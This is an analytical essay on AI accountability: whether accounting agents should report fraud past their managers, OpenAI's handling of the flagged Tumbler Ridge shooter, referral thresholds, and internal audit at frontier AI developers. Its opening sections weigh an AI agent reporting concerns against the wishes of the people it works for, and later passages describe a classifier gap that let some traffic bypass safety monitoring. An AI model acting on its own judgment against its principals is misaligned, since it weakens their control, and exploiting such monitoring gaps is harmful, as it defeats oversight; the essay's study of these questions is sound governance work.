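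### What restraint leaves uncovered

These arguments assume that the agent can raise its concern with an honest person. In the accounting example, the manager who gives the agent its instructions may be the one stealing the money, in which case raising the concern with him would only warn him.

This matters more as agents replace staff. Large frauds have usually needed the cooperation or silence of many employees, any of whom might talk. Suppose a fraud passes through the hands of ten clerks, each with an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 65%. If the company replaces nine of the clerks with agents that never report anything, the chance falls to 10%. A strict rule of silence therefore removes a safeguard that nobody designed and that the law has long relied on, most thoroughly in the companies that automate most. An agent that refuses to take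 part will slow the fraud down, but the manager can make that payment himself or switch to another model.

The developer's own monitoring only partly fills the gap. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI referred cases to the police when they involved an imminent physical threat or a severe risk to public safety. Falsified safety data for a medicine might qualify, but payments to a fictitious supplier almost certainly would not.

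OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. If developers come to trust that judgement with a company's accounts, it becomes harder to argue that the model can't recognise a blatant theft. The best reply is that a user can correct a model that misjudges how to file an invoice, but nobody can withdraw an accusation made to the police.

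The rule is hardest to defend when lives are threatened, because even a small chance of harm can then justify acting. If failing to prevent a killing is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, weighing the two harms favours a report at any probability above 0.1%. The risk of false alarms therefore can't justify restraint by itself, but the presence of a human reviewer who is on duty and able to call the police can. If she answers within ten minutes and screens out most of the false alarms, letting the model call the police directly helps only when the harm would happen in those ten minutes. If nobody is on duty until Monday, the argument for restraint largely fails. A developer that forbids its models to report threats to the police is therefore obliged to keep reviewers on duty who can.

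For fraud and other slower harms, a company can give its agent a channel for reporting concerns to a fixed recipient. Someone other than the agent's usual manager would choose the recipient before the agent starts work. The agent could send concerns and the relevant documents to that recipient, but not to anyone else, such as a journalist. The recipient could find out whether the supplier had changed its name, and would then decide what to do. This restores only part of what the nine clerks provided, because nine copies of one model would tend to overlook the same frauds.

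A reporting channel fails when the company's owner is the thief and controls everyone who receives the reports. A fraudster working alone doesn't have to worry that an employee will talk, but there has been a limit to how much one person could steal without help. Agents that do the work of a whole accounts department and report only to the owner would raise that limit considerably. The law could require companies above a certain size to have an outside recipient for the agent's reports, as it already requires many of them to have an outside auditor, and the agent would still do no more than report.

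## Who answers when a flag is overruled

The person who receives an accounting agent's report may read it and do nothing. She will often be right, since many reports are false alarms. If she is wrong, people will want to know who dismissed the warning and why. Accountability requires a named decision-maker, a record of the reasons, made at the time, someone entitled to question those reasons, and consequences if they were poor. The consequences should depend more on the reasons than on the outcome, because a sound decision can end badly.

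An organisation can have some elements of accountability without others. A company that announces that "our team determined" something reports a decision without naming who made it. An ombudsman may have the power to demand an explanation even though the ombudsman's findings change nothing.

Separating detection from enforcement can make responsibility clearer. A reviewer who flags a conversation and then dismisses her own flag leaves little trace of her doubts. If she has to pass the flag to someone else to decide, they may leave a written record of any disagreement, and she can later testify that the other person knew about the danger.

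Separating detection from enforcement can also make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. Suppose a chatbot user describes a violent plan. Engineers have set the classifier's threshold, a reviewer escalates the conversation, an investigator recommends calling the police, a lawyer advises on privacy, and an executive decides not to call. If the user then attacks someone, the executive can truthfully say that he listened to the lawyer, and everyone else can truthfully say that they did their jobs. To avoid this, the company has to name in advance the person who will decide, and hold the others responsible only for the quality of what they passed on.

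### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, spent several days describing scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter for part of its account, reports that an automated system flagged the posts and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account, but its leaders decided not to alert the police.

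She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning violators missed. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the flag, the human review and the ban in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police. The company may have applied this threshold correctly, since the shooting was eight months away and Van Rootselaar may not have begun to plan it. But a test of imminence excludes early warnings, which give police and doctors the most time to act.

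O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a case could qualify even if the user had not mentioned a target, a method and a time. Under the new protocol, she said, the company would refer the June account to the police.

She dates the work with outside experts on these criteria to "several months ago", so at least some of it probably came before the shooting. She does not say whether anyone applied the new criteria to old cases. A company that lowers its threshold should recheck old cases, because the ones it narrowly rejected are the most likely to qualify now. If OpenAI had 300 such cases and each took an hour to reread, one person could finish in about eight weeks.

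The ban may also have made the danger harder to see, because Van Rootselaar moved from an account whose history OpenAI knew to one with no history. The ban is easy to defend, since leaving the first account open would have meant continuing to provide a chatbot to someone who might be planning an attack. But when a company bans a user it has considered reporting, it should expect the user to come back and should set a date to look for them.

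### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). That month OpenAI publicly described its review process. Trained staff assess each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. Investigators then rate escalated cases against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. The company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Imminence was already part of the standard, but the criteria for finding it are now looser.

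On October 30, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges. The number could reflect the looser criteria, more users, or better detection.

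The same announcement added responses milder than calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A parent can check on a child without involving the police, but this would not always help, since Van Rootselaar's mother was one of her victims.

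OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. To show how well OpenAI's referral decisions work, each report would need to include how often investigators recommended a referral, how often someone overruled them, and what happened next. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not listed the measures it will publish.

### Who overruled whom

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. Thirty more complaints followed on September 2, with a new allegation that public-relations officials had overruled the safety team. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes both the complaints and a reply from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. The two sides disagree on most of what matters for accountability:

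| Question | The plaintiffs' allegation | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the threat? | Investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people | The company found no credible and imminent planning |
| Who decided? | Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Lehane had no part in the original decision |
| To whom do investigators report? | Lehane and Altman approve police referrals | Investigators and the legal department report to Kwon |
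| What influenced the decision? | The company's public image | Safety and privacy, with no political or public-relations factors |

OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged, reviewed and banned the account, and did not refer it. The Journal's report of an internal debate relies on unnamed sources. The claim about Lehane, who is not a defendant, has less support. One complaint makes it "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs think it is true but do not know it first-hand.

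The accounts of what the reviewers wanted also differ. The Journal describes a divided group. The complaints Bond quotes describe a team that reached a conclusion and made a recommendation. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports a claim that two employees who reviewed the account recommended contacting the authorities. These accounts could all be true, but a leader who sides with half of a divided group acts quite differently from one who overrules a unanimous team.

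In reply, Kwon denied that one man made the decision but did not say who did. OpenAI told the Journal that its general policy lets human reviewers refer conversations to the police when they find an imminent risk, yet the Journal reports that leaders made this decision. Reviewers may handle clear cases themselves and escalate doubtful ones, but an outsider could not tell from the policy who answers for those.

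If Kwon's description is right, one executive oversees both the investigators and the lawyers, so there is at least a single person to question. But this does not make the decision independent of the company's interests. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining such safety systems are those who profit from them.

### Who may question the decision

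For now, the plaintiffs are trying to question it in court. By November 19 there were 41 lawsuits, including one from British Columbia. The province wants its costs repaid. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Such an order could give a judge partial control over the referral threshold.

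OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the shooting involves the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun laws. The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was in California. Each side has a point, since the harm and the police were in British Columbia but the decision was made elsewhere.

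In November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits. According to McIntyre, the company argues that it has no duty to warn the police of impending violence and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. California's courts have held that psychotherapists must protect people whom their patients threaten. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, arguing that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

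The comparison with a therapist is also imperfect because a therapist knows her patient and can ask him what he meant. OpenAI's reviewers have a transcript from someone they have never met, and must sort through the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. But they have more information than most strangers would, because people may tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else.

If OpenAI wins on the duty to warn, the plaintiffs may never learn who made the decision. The company is also trying to keep thousands of the shooter's messages sealed, for which there are decent reasons, such as the privacy of people she mentioned and the risk of imitators. A judge could protect those interests by reading the messages and the internal debate privately, and someone outside the company would still examine the reasons for its decision.

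### Would the investigators have done better?

If the complaints are accurate, letting OpenAI's investigators make the final decision would have led to a referral in this case, which is an argument for giving them that authority. But it is uncertain whether the police would then have prevented the shooting. According to the Journal, they had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. A report of violent fantasies might have persuaded them to do more, or they might have taken no further action.

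One case also can't show which arrangement is better overall. Suppose that in one year, investigators examine 1,000 escalated accounts, ten of which belong to people who will commit serious violence unless someone stops them. The investigators recommend referring 300 accounts, including eight of the ten. Executives approve 100 of these, including five of the eight, and overrule the rest. If a referral prevents an attack half the time, letting the investigators decide would prevent 1.5 more attacks a year on average. It would also send the police after 197 more people who would have hurt nobody. Under the cost rule, this is worthwhile if an attack is more than about 131 times as bad as a needless referral.

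Most people would accept that exchange to stop a school shooting, but the executives could get the same result by keeping the final decision and adopting the investigators' threshold. O'Leary's letter describes a change of this kind. OpenAI altered its criteria and says the new ones would have been enough for a referral. Investigators with full authority might also have decided against a referral if they had to follow the June 2025 criteria.

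Letting investigators decide instead of executives helps if investigators judge the same evidence better, or if executives consider something they should ignore, such as bad publicity. An auditor could look for the second problem if investigators recorded a probability of violence with each recommendation. Executives who only apply a stricter standard will mostly reject the cases with the lowest probabilities. If they instead reject the cases most likely to embarrass the company, whatever the probability, the plaintiffs' explanation becomes more plausible. The auditor needs to study only the cases where the two groups disagree, because the others come out the same way whoever decides.

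Public cases make overruling look worse than it is. If an executive wrongly rejects a referral, a shooting may follow and be widely reported, but nobody notices the investigators' mistakes that executives correctly overrule. If investigators had the final say, more of the complaints would come from people whom the police had questioned or arrested for no good reason.

Hindsight makes the June decision look easier too. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who describe gun violence at length to a chatbot goes on to attack someone, and that Van Rootselaar's messages were of a kind 100 times as common among future attackers as among the rest. Given the evidence in June, the probability that she would attack someone would have been about 1%. An investigator would have been right to think that she would probably never hurt anyone, but would still have had reason to call the police if a missed attack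 is more than 99 times as bad as a needless referral.

OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account has a similar weakness, because the people who checked knew what had happened. A fairer test would mix the June file with 200 others from the same period, remove identifying details and give them all to reviewers unfamiliar with the case. Because the shooting is so well known, a language model trained before February 2026 might be a useful additional judge. The company should also count how many of the other files the new protocol would refer, since catching the attacker is much less impressive if the protocol refers half of everyone than if it refers five people.

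### What a wrong referral does

A needless referral may do far more harm than an awkward visit from the police. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of telling ChatGPT over two months of chats that he meant to kill his young son and attack the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

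OpenAI linked to a report of this case to support its statement that referrals help disrupt violent plots. The case is still unresolved, and the referral may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail. If one in 20 of the 197 extra people in the earlier example spent 54 days in custody, about ten people would be held for a combined total of more than 500 days.

The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer wrote, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him, or whether he was answering a question or continuing a story. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports that experts question the limits of such evidence and stress the need to see whole conversations. A judge has to answer for ordering someone's detention, but OpenAI has to answer for whether the file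 it sent was complete.

Referrals also affect people whom nobody reports. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, by Al-Sibai, describes many users' anger when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might pass threats to the police. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot, which then can't direct him to help. The backlash came after the June decision, so it can't explain that decision, but it shows that a company risks criticism for reporting too much as well as too little.

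### Blame without control

When a case goes wrong, blame often falls on the last person who handled it, who becomes the "liability sponge" that Fink warns about. A reviewer has real control only if she has the relevant facts, enough time to consider them, and the power to choose a different response. If she has to review 200 flagged conversations in an eight-hour shift, she has 2.4 minutes for each, including those that run to dozens of pages. If she then dismisses a long conversation whose worst passage is near the end, the decision is recorded under her name, but the manager who set the workload had more influence over it.

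An investigator has even less control when the leaders reject their recommendation. Kwon told Bond that OpenAI's staff know they may face "a decision that they'll think about for the rest of their lives". If the Journal's account is right, some of them have to live with a decision they argued against.

A company can test whether a reviewer deserves blame for wrongly dismissing a flag by putting a disguised copy of the same conversation into ten colleagues' queues. If nine of them also dismiss it, disciplining her will achieve little, because almost anyone in her position would have made the same mistake, and the company should change the workload, the instructions or the information reviewers see. If nine escalate it, the error is more plausibly her own.

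Unfair blame also changes how reviewers judge later cases. Suppose society considers a missed attack 1,000 times as bad as a needless referral, which sets the threshold for referral at about a 0.1% chance of an attack. A reviewer who would lose her job over a missed attack, but would never hear about a needless referral, might privately treat the miss as 10,000 times as bad. Her threshold would then be about 0.01%. She would protect herself by referring far more people, and police officers would have less time for each report. To prevent this, the company has to trace needless referrals as carefully as missed attacks and tell reviewers about both.

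The executive who overrules a recommendation should sign the decision. He could record which criterion the case failed to meet, what new evidence would change his mind, and when someone will review the case again. In June 2025, he might have written that the user had named no target or date, and that a new account or any change in the criteria should reopen the case. The note would have taken ten minutes to write. If his reasons were good, it would also protect him from later claims that he had acted on worse ones.

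### Trusted flaggers and appeals in the EU

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives people outside a company some of these rights. Under the Act, national regulators can grant "trusted flagger" status to organisations that are independent of online platforms and have expertise in finding particular kinds of illegal content. Platforms must give trusted flaggers' notices priority, but they still decide what to do about them.

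Suppose a child-protection charity with this status reports a post. The platform must tell the charity what it decided and how to contest the decision. If it removes the post, it must give the author a statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on, the rule the post broke and whether software made the decision. Either side has at least six months to complain to the platform, which can't use software alone to decide the complaint. They can then go to a certified dispute body, whose rulings are not binding, or to court. A charity that files too many inaccurate notices can lose its status, and a platform that breaks the Act faces fines of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

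The charity can appeal when the platform ignores its flag, which is the important difference from the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI's published appeals are for users. *Transparency & content moderation* says the company "may" give users reasons when it acts against them and "may" reassess the case if they complain. OpenAI's April account says more firmly that the company reviews appeals. Neither document describes an appeal for an investigator who thinks the company was wrong not to act. A company could provide one by letting any investigator take a rejected referral to a second executive, outside the chain of command of the executive who rejected it.

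Trusted flaggers would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, even if the Act applied in Canada, because they report content they can see, and nobody outside OpenAI could see the conversations. Police referrals also don't fit a system that notifies users and invites them to appeal, because a warning could lead a dangerous person to act sooner or destroy evidence. Instead, an independent reviewer could examine a sample of referrals and rejected recommendations afterwards, and the company could notify people once the police had closed their cases.

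Under a separate rule in the Act, a hosting service must promptly tell the authorities if it suspects that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. The danger need not be imminent, so the rule requires earlier reports than OpenAI's 2025 threshold did. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists reports the company publishes under the Act, but that does not settle which of the Act's duties apply to ChatGPT conversations.

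The same page shows how much difference a legal duty might make. US law requires companies to report any apparent child sexual abuse material that they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, compared with just over 200 police referrals in the third quarter. Much of the gap must arise because an illegal image is often easier to identify than a sincere threat. But the law also specifies what companies must report and to whom, which leaves executives little room to overrule a correct flag.

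A similar clearinghouse for threats of violence could combine reports from several companies with what the police already know, which OpenAI could not do with Van Rootselaar's history. It could also discard weak reports before they reached an officer. But it would keep a central file on thousands of people who had committed no crime, so legislators would need to limit how long it kept each report and give someone the power to inspect its decisions.

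## Internal audit, which reports but does not manage

Most people questioning OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge account are outsiders, and they began after the shooting. A company can also employ people to examine its decisions and controls before anything goes wrong. Internal auditors do this in banks, listed companies and public bodies. They can look into almost any part of the organisation and report what they find to its board, but they can't order anyone to fix problems.

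### The Three Lines Model

The Three Lines Model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020), is the best-known account of where auditors fit in a company. It divides the work on risk among three groups. The first line runs the company's operations and is responsible for their risks. The second line has specialist knowledge of those risks, and it monitors and challenges the first. In the model, both belong to management. Internal audit is the third line, and it gives the board independent assurance about the work of the other two.

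At a chatbot company, the engineers who run the classifiers are in the first line. The safety team that writes the content policy and checks error rates is in the second. An auditor would ask whether the classifiers run on all the traffic the policy covers, and whether the safety team would notice if they didn't.

The board needs internal audit because outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from executives. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that executives may tell directors what they want to hear. The chief auditor reports how far the board can trust the chief risk officer's estimate of the company's risks.

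Internal audit, the third line, adds protection only if it looks for failures itself. Suppose each line misses one serious control failure in five. If all three look independently, 0.8% of failures go undetected. If the auditors only read the safety team's reports, they miss whatever that team missed, and 4% go undetected, the same as if the company had no auditors.

Schuett says most listed companies have adopted the model, though it has critics. The IIA replaced its statement of the model on July 8, 2026. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, internal audit is still the independent third line.

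### Why auditors may not take management decisions

An auditor who decides how to repair a faulty classifier may later have to judge whether her own repair works. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) call this danger self-review bias, a lack of critical distance from one's own work.

Under the standards, an auditor may not assess an activity she was previously responsible for, and her objectivity is presumed impaired if she gives assurance on it within 12 months. A chief auditor who temporarily takes on a management job must have an independent third party audit that area until 12 months after the job ends. If the job is permanent, the company must find another source of assurance, such as an outside firm that reports to the board.

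The standards allow these double roles partly because a small company may be unable to afford a separate compliance team. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026) warns that such arrangements can blur responsibilities and lead auditors to review their own work, and asks the IIA not to present them as the normal structure. The final statement requires safeguards when a chief auditor takes on second-line duties.

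Twelve months is a rough limit, and the IIA tells chief auditors to consider whether it is long enough. An AI company may replace a classifier several times in a year, so an engineer who becomes an auditor might have no stake in the current version after six months. But she might still be attached to the general approach, or to former colleagues, after two years.

Auditors may recommend a repair, but if managers adopt every recommendation without examining it, the auditors have what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over the repair. An auditor who later checks that repair is then, in effect, reviewing their own decision. To avoid this, the auditor could describe the fault and let managers propose the repair, or a colleague could do the later check.

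An auditor who hopes to become a manager has a different conflict of interest. Suppose a promotion into the product team is worth $200,000 to her, and reporting an embarrassing fault would cut her chance of getting it from 30% to 20%. Reporting the fault then costs her $20,000 on average. The prospect of promotion works like the bribe in Tirole's model of collusion, except that nobody has to offer her anything, so an investigator has no corrupt agreement to discover.

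Pay can create similar problems. Evaluating auditors mainly on the opinions of the managers they audit rewards silence, and measuring them by the number of findings rewards them for reporting trivial faults. The IIA warns against both practices. A company could forbid auditors to join a team they have recently audited, but it might then struggle to recruit AI specialists who see auditing as a step towards another job.

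### The path of a finding

Suppose an auditor examines the biological classifiers at a company with the same gap Anthropic had, where contractors' conversations bypass the classifiers. She begins with a criterion, here the company's policy that the classifiers check all outside users. She then establishes the actual condition, and any difference between the two is a potential finding.

The internal auditor's evidence has to be relevant, reliable and sufficient. Records from the computers that run the models would be more reliable than the safety team's own list of monitored platforms, and she can obtain them directly. Her evidence is sufficient if another competent person could repeat her work and reach the same conclusion.

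The auditor then works with managers to find the cause, in this case a software setting meant only for internal use. She also estimates how likely the gap is to cause harm and how bad the harm could be. If the risk is significant, she must report the gap as a finding, even if the managers would rather fix it quietly.

The auditor can recommend a repair, ask managers for a plan, or develop one with them, but the managers must carry it out. The company must have a procedure for settling disagreements between the auditor and managers that lets both sides explain their positions. The IIA suggests that each side could attach a statement to the final report, so a director would see the disagreement and not just a compromise. The report must name the people responsible for the repair and give a planned completion date.

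Auditors then ask about progress, record it in a tracking system and, for the more serious findings, test whether the repair works. In this example, the auditor could send a prohibited request from a contractor's account. If the date passes without a repair, she must get an explanation from the managers and discuss it with the chief auditor.

The chief auditor then decides whether the managers have, by delay or inaction, accepted more risk than the company is willing to tolerate. This rule is useful because managers can leave a problem unfixed without ever openly rejecting the finding. They may agree in March that the gap is serious, promise a repair by May and still be promising one in September.

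Under *Lesson 13*, a course by Illinois's State Internal Audit Advisory Board (SIAAB), the chief auditor next tries to agree on a new plan with the managers responsible. If that fails, she must raise the matter with senior management, and if they don't resolve it, she must take it to the organization's board. The board then decides what to do, as she is not responsible for resolving the risk.

The course also teaches that the record of such a disagreement should include the managers' reasons, the date and the name of the person who accepted the risk. An OpenAI executive could have written a similar note in June 2025.

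### Access and a direct line to the board

A chief auditor's power comes from her access to information and her ability to report what she finds. The IIA standards call for unrestricted access to the records, staff and property that auditors need. If managers withhold something and won't reach an agreement, she must tell the board, so refusing to show her a log may attract more attention than the log itself would have.

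Reporting directly to the board protects her from subtler pressure. The board authorises her appointment and removal, so the chief executive can't dismiss her alone. It approves her budget and audit plan, which makes it harder for managers to underfund an investigation or steer it towards harmless subjects. It also meets her without managers present, at least once a year and preferably every quarter.

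A chief auditor usually has a second boss for administrative matters, ideally the chief executive. Reporting to another executive can create a conflict of interest. The Institute of Internal Auditors gives the example of a chief auditor who reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which that officer also runs. An AI company would have the same problem if its chief auditor worked for the head of research and audited the research department's safety tests.

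The Society for Corporate Governance, whose members include corporate secretaries and lawyers, objects to treating such features as a checklist. It argues that companies can achieve independence in different ways and that auditors must also follow ordinary company policies. That is reasonable for administrative matters, such as who approves the chief auditor's expenses. But it is hard to think of a substitute for the board's control over her dismissal, because if the chief executive could fire her alone, she would risk her job with every report that criticised him.

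An internal auditor may also learn more because she can't punish anyone. An engineer may speak more freely to someone who can't cancel his project, much as pilots report more freely to NASA than to the aviation regulator. Engineers have less protection than those pilots, since audit reports go to senior people and name those who must make repairs. Auditors can protect them better by leaving out the names of staff who told them about a fault.

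### What auditors could check at an AI developer

Schuett argues that internal audit could help companies building the most capable AI models by finding safety practices that don't work. The people who test a model for dangerous capabilities are often the people who built it, and they have reasons to release it quickly. They may skip a test, or play down a worrying result without meaning to. An auditor could examine how they chose the tests and challenge how they interpreted the results. She could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework, especially when that would mean an expensive pause.

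Schuett also suggests that whistleblowers could take their concerns to auditors, because auditors are independent of management but can still handle confidential information inside the company. The accounting agent in the earlier example could likewise raise concerns with the chief auditor, since the agent's manager wouldn't normally control the chief auditor's appointment.

The evidence that internal audit improves companies comes mostly from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. These associations don't show how much of the improvement internal audit causes, since a well-run company may also be more willing to pay for good auditors. Other studies he cites find that internal auditors constantly struggle to stay independent of senior management.

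A more practical design comes from Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They divide the possible subjects of an audit into three levels:

| Level | Example of a question | How quickly the answer becomes outdated | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests reveal the model's dangerous capabilities? | Quickly | High |
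| System | Do the classifiers and logs cover all traffic? | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowly | Low |

Governance audits cost the least, but they can make a company look safer than it is. Gomez and colleagues describe the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Equifax had documented policies for handling risks and incidents, but its staff had left known security flaws unpatched, and attackers used them. An auditor who read only the policies might have approved the company's security. Auditing only the systems shows whether a company would notice an attack on its safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed.

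### Who does the work and what they see

A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Its own auditors know the company and can work inside its secure systems, but people outside the company may not believe their conclusions. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it may also sell consulting to the company and so have a reason to please it. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists when needed. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo began with fully outsourced auditors and had largely moved the work in-house by 2024.

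Giving auditors access is harder at an AI developer than at most companies, because an auditor who can copy a model's weights is a security risk. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, is fairly safe to share. Procedural information describes how the safeguards should work, which could help an attacker get around them. Operational information, including interviews and incident records, shows how staff actually use the safeguards. Technical information includes logs, test results and the weights, and carries the greatest security risk.

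Auditors who see only the first two kinds can judge whether a safeguard is well designed but not whether it works. In the contractor example, the written policy would have looked fine, and only the technical records would have shown the gap.

Companies have already given outsiders limited access. OpenAI let Apollo Research, a safety lab, read the private reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk using interviews, written answers and a checklist. When a company won't allow enough access for a firm conclusion, auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain what they couldn't check.

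Restricting sensitive information to the company's own auditors protects it from theft, but outside specialists then depend on an insider's account. A specialist could solve this by designing a test that an internal auditor runs on the company's machines, then checking the results without seeing the weights.

### Commitment 8 and current practice

The European Union has given developers a new reason to arrange such checks. Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) concerns responsibility for systemic risks, the large-scale risks that the most capable models pose. According to Gomez and colleagues, a developer that signs the code must define, assign and document responsibility for assessing how well it identifies, reduces and monitors these risks. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body.

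The commitment lets the company choose who carries out the assessment and how to organise the work, so the assessment's value will depend heavily on how much access and independence the company allows.

The code is also voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission's power to enforce them began only a year later.

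There is little public evidence that leading developers have an internal audit function for these risks. Schuett found none at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, but he relied on public information and noted that companies might call the function something else or keep it private. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found that most assurance at frontier developers covered narrow technical questions. Outside groups tested particular capabilities, and companies obtained security certificates, but there was little sign of anyone checking governance across a whole company or compliance with its safety framework.

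Some developers may have part of an internal audit function. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company, and internal audit is standard at listed companies. Alphabet's auditors may therefore have authority over Google DeepMind, but auditors who mainly check accounts would tell the board little about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has a team whose job is to show how its alignment methods could fail. That team covers some of the model level, but it would count as internal audit only if it also examined the company's wider controls and reported to the board independently of management.

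### Too slow for model releases

The most obvious objection is that auditors work too slowly. High-risk subjects usually get an audit once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. At that rate, three releases could pass between audits. An audit plan can also become outdated. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people still directed its model closely, and by November it had found a campaign in which AI did most of the work.

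The contractor gap at Anthropic lasted about eleven months. A yearly check of that control would have had roughly a 92% chance of falling within the gap, but on average it would have come five and a half months after the gap opened. A quarterly check would have come after about six weeks. An automatic alarm for platforms that produce no flags would probably have gone off within a week.

Auditors are therefore a poor substitute for live monitoring. They are more useful for checking that the alarm exists, that it covers every platform and that someone responds to it. These facts change more slowly than the models. An auditor can also examine the process for approving releases without examining every release.

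For urgent problems, Gomez and colleagues suggest special reviews that take six to eight weeks. That is 40 to 50 percent of the time between major releases, so a review that began only when a model was ready would finish too late unless the company delayed the release. They also recommend continuous auditing, in which software collects evidence automatically. This works well for logs and access controls, but someone then has to audit the software.

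Auditors can't stop a release, but their findings may persuade others to delay it. Schuett argues that waiting can benefit the company too, citing the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is weak, because auditors who examine risk management wouldn't normally check a chatbot's answers before a demonstration. A better argument is that if a finding is serious enough to delay a release, the company probably needed to know about it first.

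### Too little technical knowledge

Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, so Schuett recommends training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. Specialists from the company's own safety teams are the easiest to find, but they may have to stay away from their former projects for a year. If a company hires as auditors four of its safety engineers who all worked on its biological tests, none of them could audit those tests at first.

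How much this matters depends on the subject. Judging whether a test underestimates a model's knowledge of viruses takes a biologist who understands language models, while discovering that some computers handle traffic without classifiers takes ordinary skill in auditing software. Anthropic's gap was of the latter kind, and a competent auditor with the right records could have found it without knowing how a classifier works. A developer could therefore begin with system and governance audits and hire outside specialists for the model tests.

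AI tools can help auditors check more records than they could read themselves. But a developer's own model may share blind spots with the systems it is checking, and using another company's model would mean sending sensitive records to a competitor unless the auditors could run it on their own machines.

### Findings that nobody acts on

If managers ignore a finding and the board agrees with them, the auditor has no further power inside the company. She can only make sure the directors know about the risk and the record shows who accepted it. This makes it harder for the directors to claim later that they weren't told, but some will still accept the risk to avoid delaying a valuable product.

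Giving auditors the power to block releases would solve that problem, but an auditor who allowed a release would share responsibility for it and would have a reason to overlook later evidence that she had been wrong. The company would then need someone else to audit her decisions.

Managers also have good reason to overrule some findings. An auditor sees the risk she investigated, but she may not see what the repair would require or which other safety work it would displace. If engineers can close a small gap in the logs or better protect the model weights, but not both, managers may be right to leave the gap open for another month.

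To check whether managers are overruling auditors for good reasons, a board should see the overdue findings in order of severity, along with the managers' reasons for each delay. A completion rate doesn't show how serious the overdue findings are. If managers fix 38 of 40 reported faults on time, the rate is 95%, but it would still be alarming if the other two were missing biological classifiers and missing logs.

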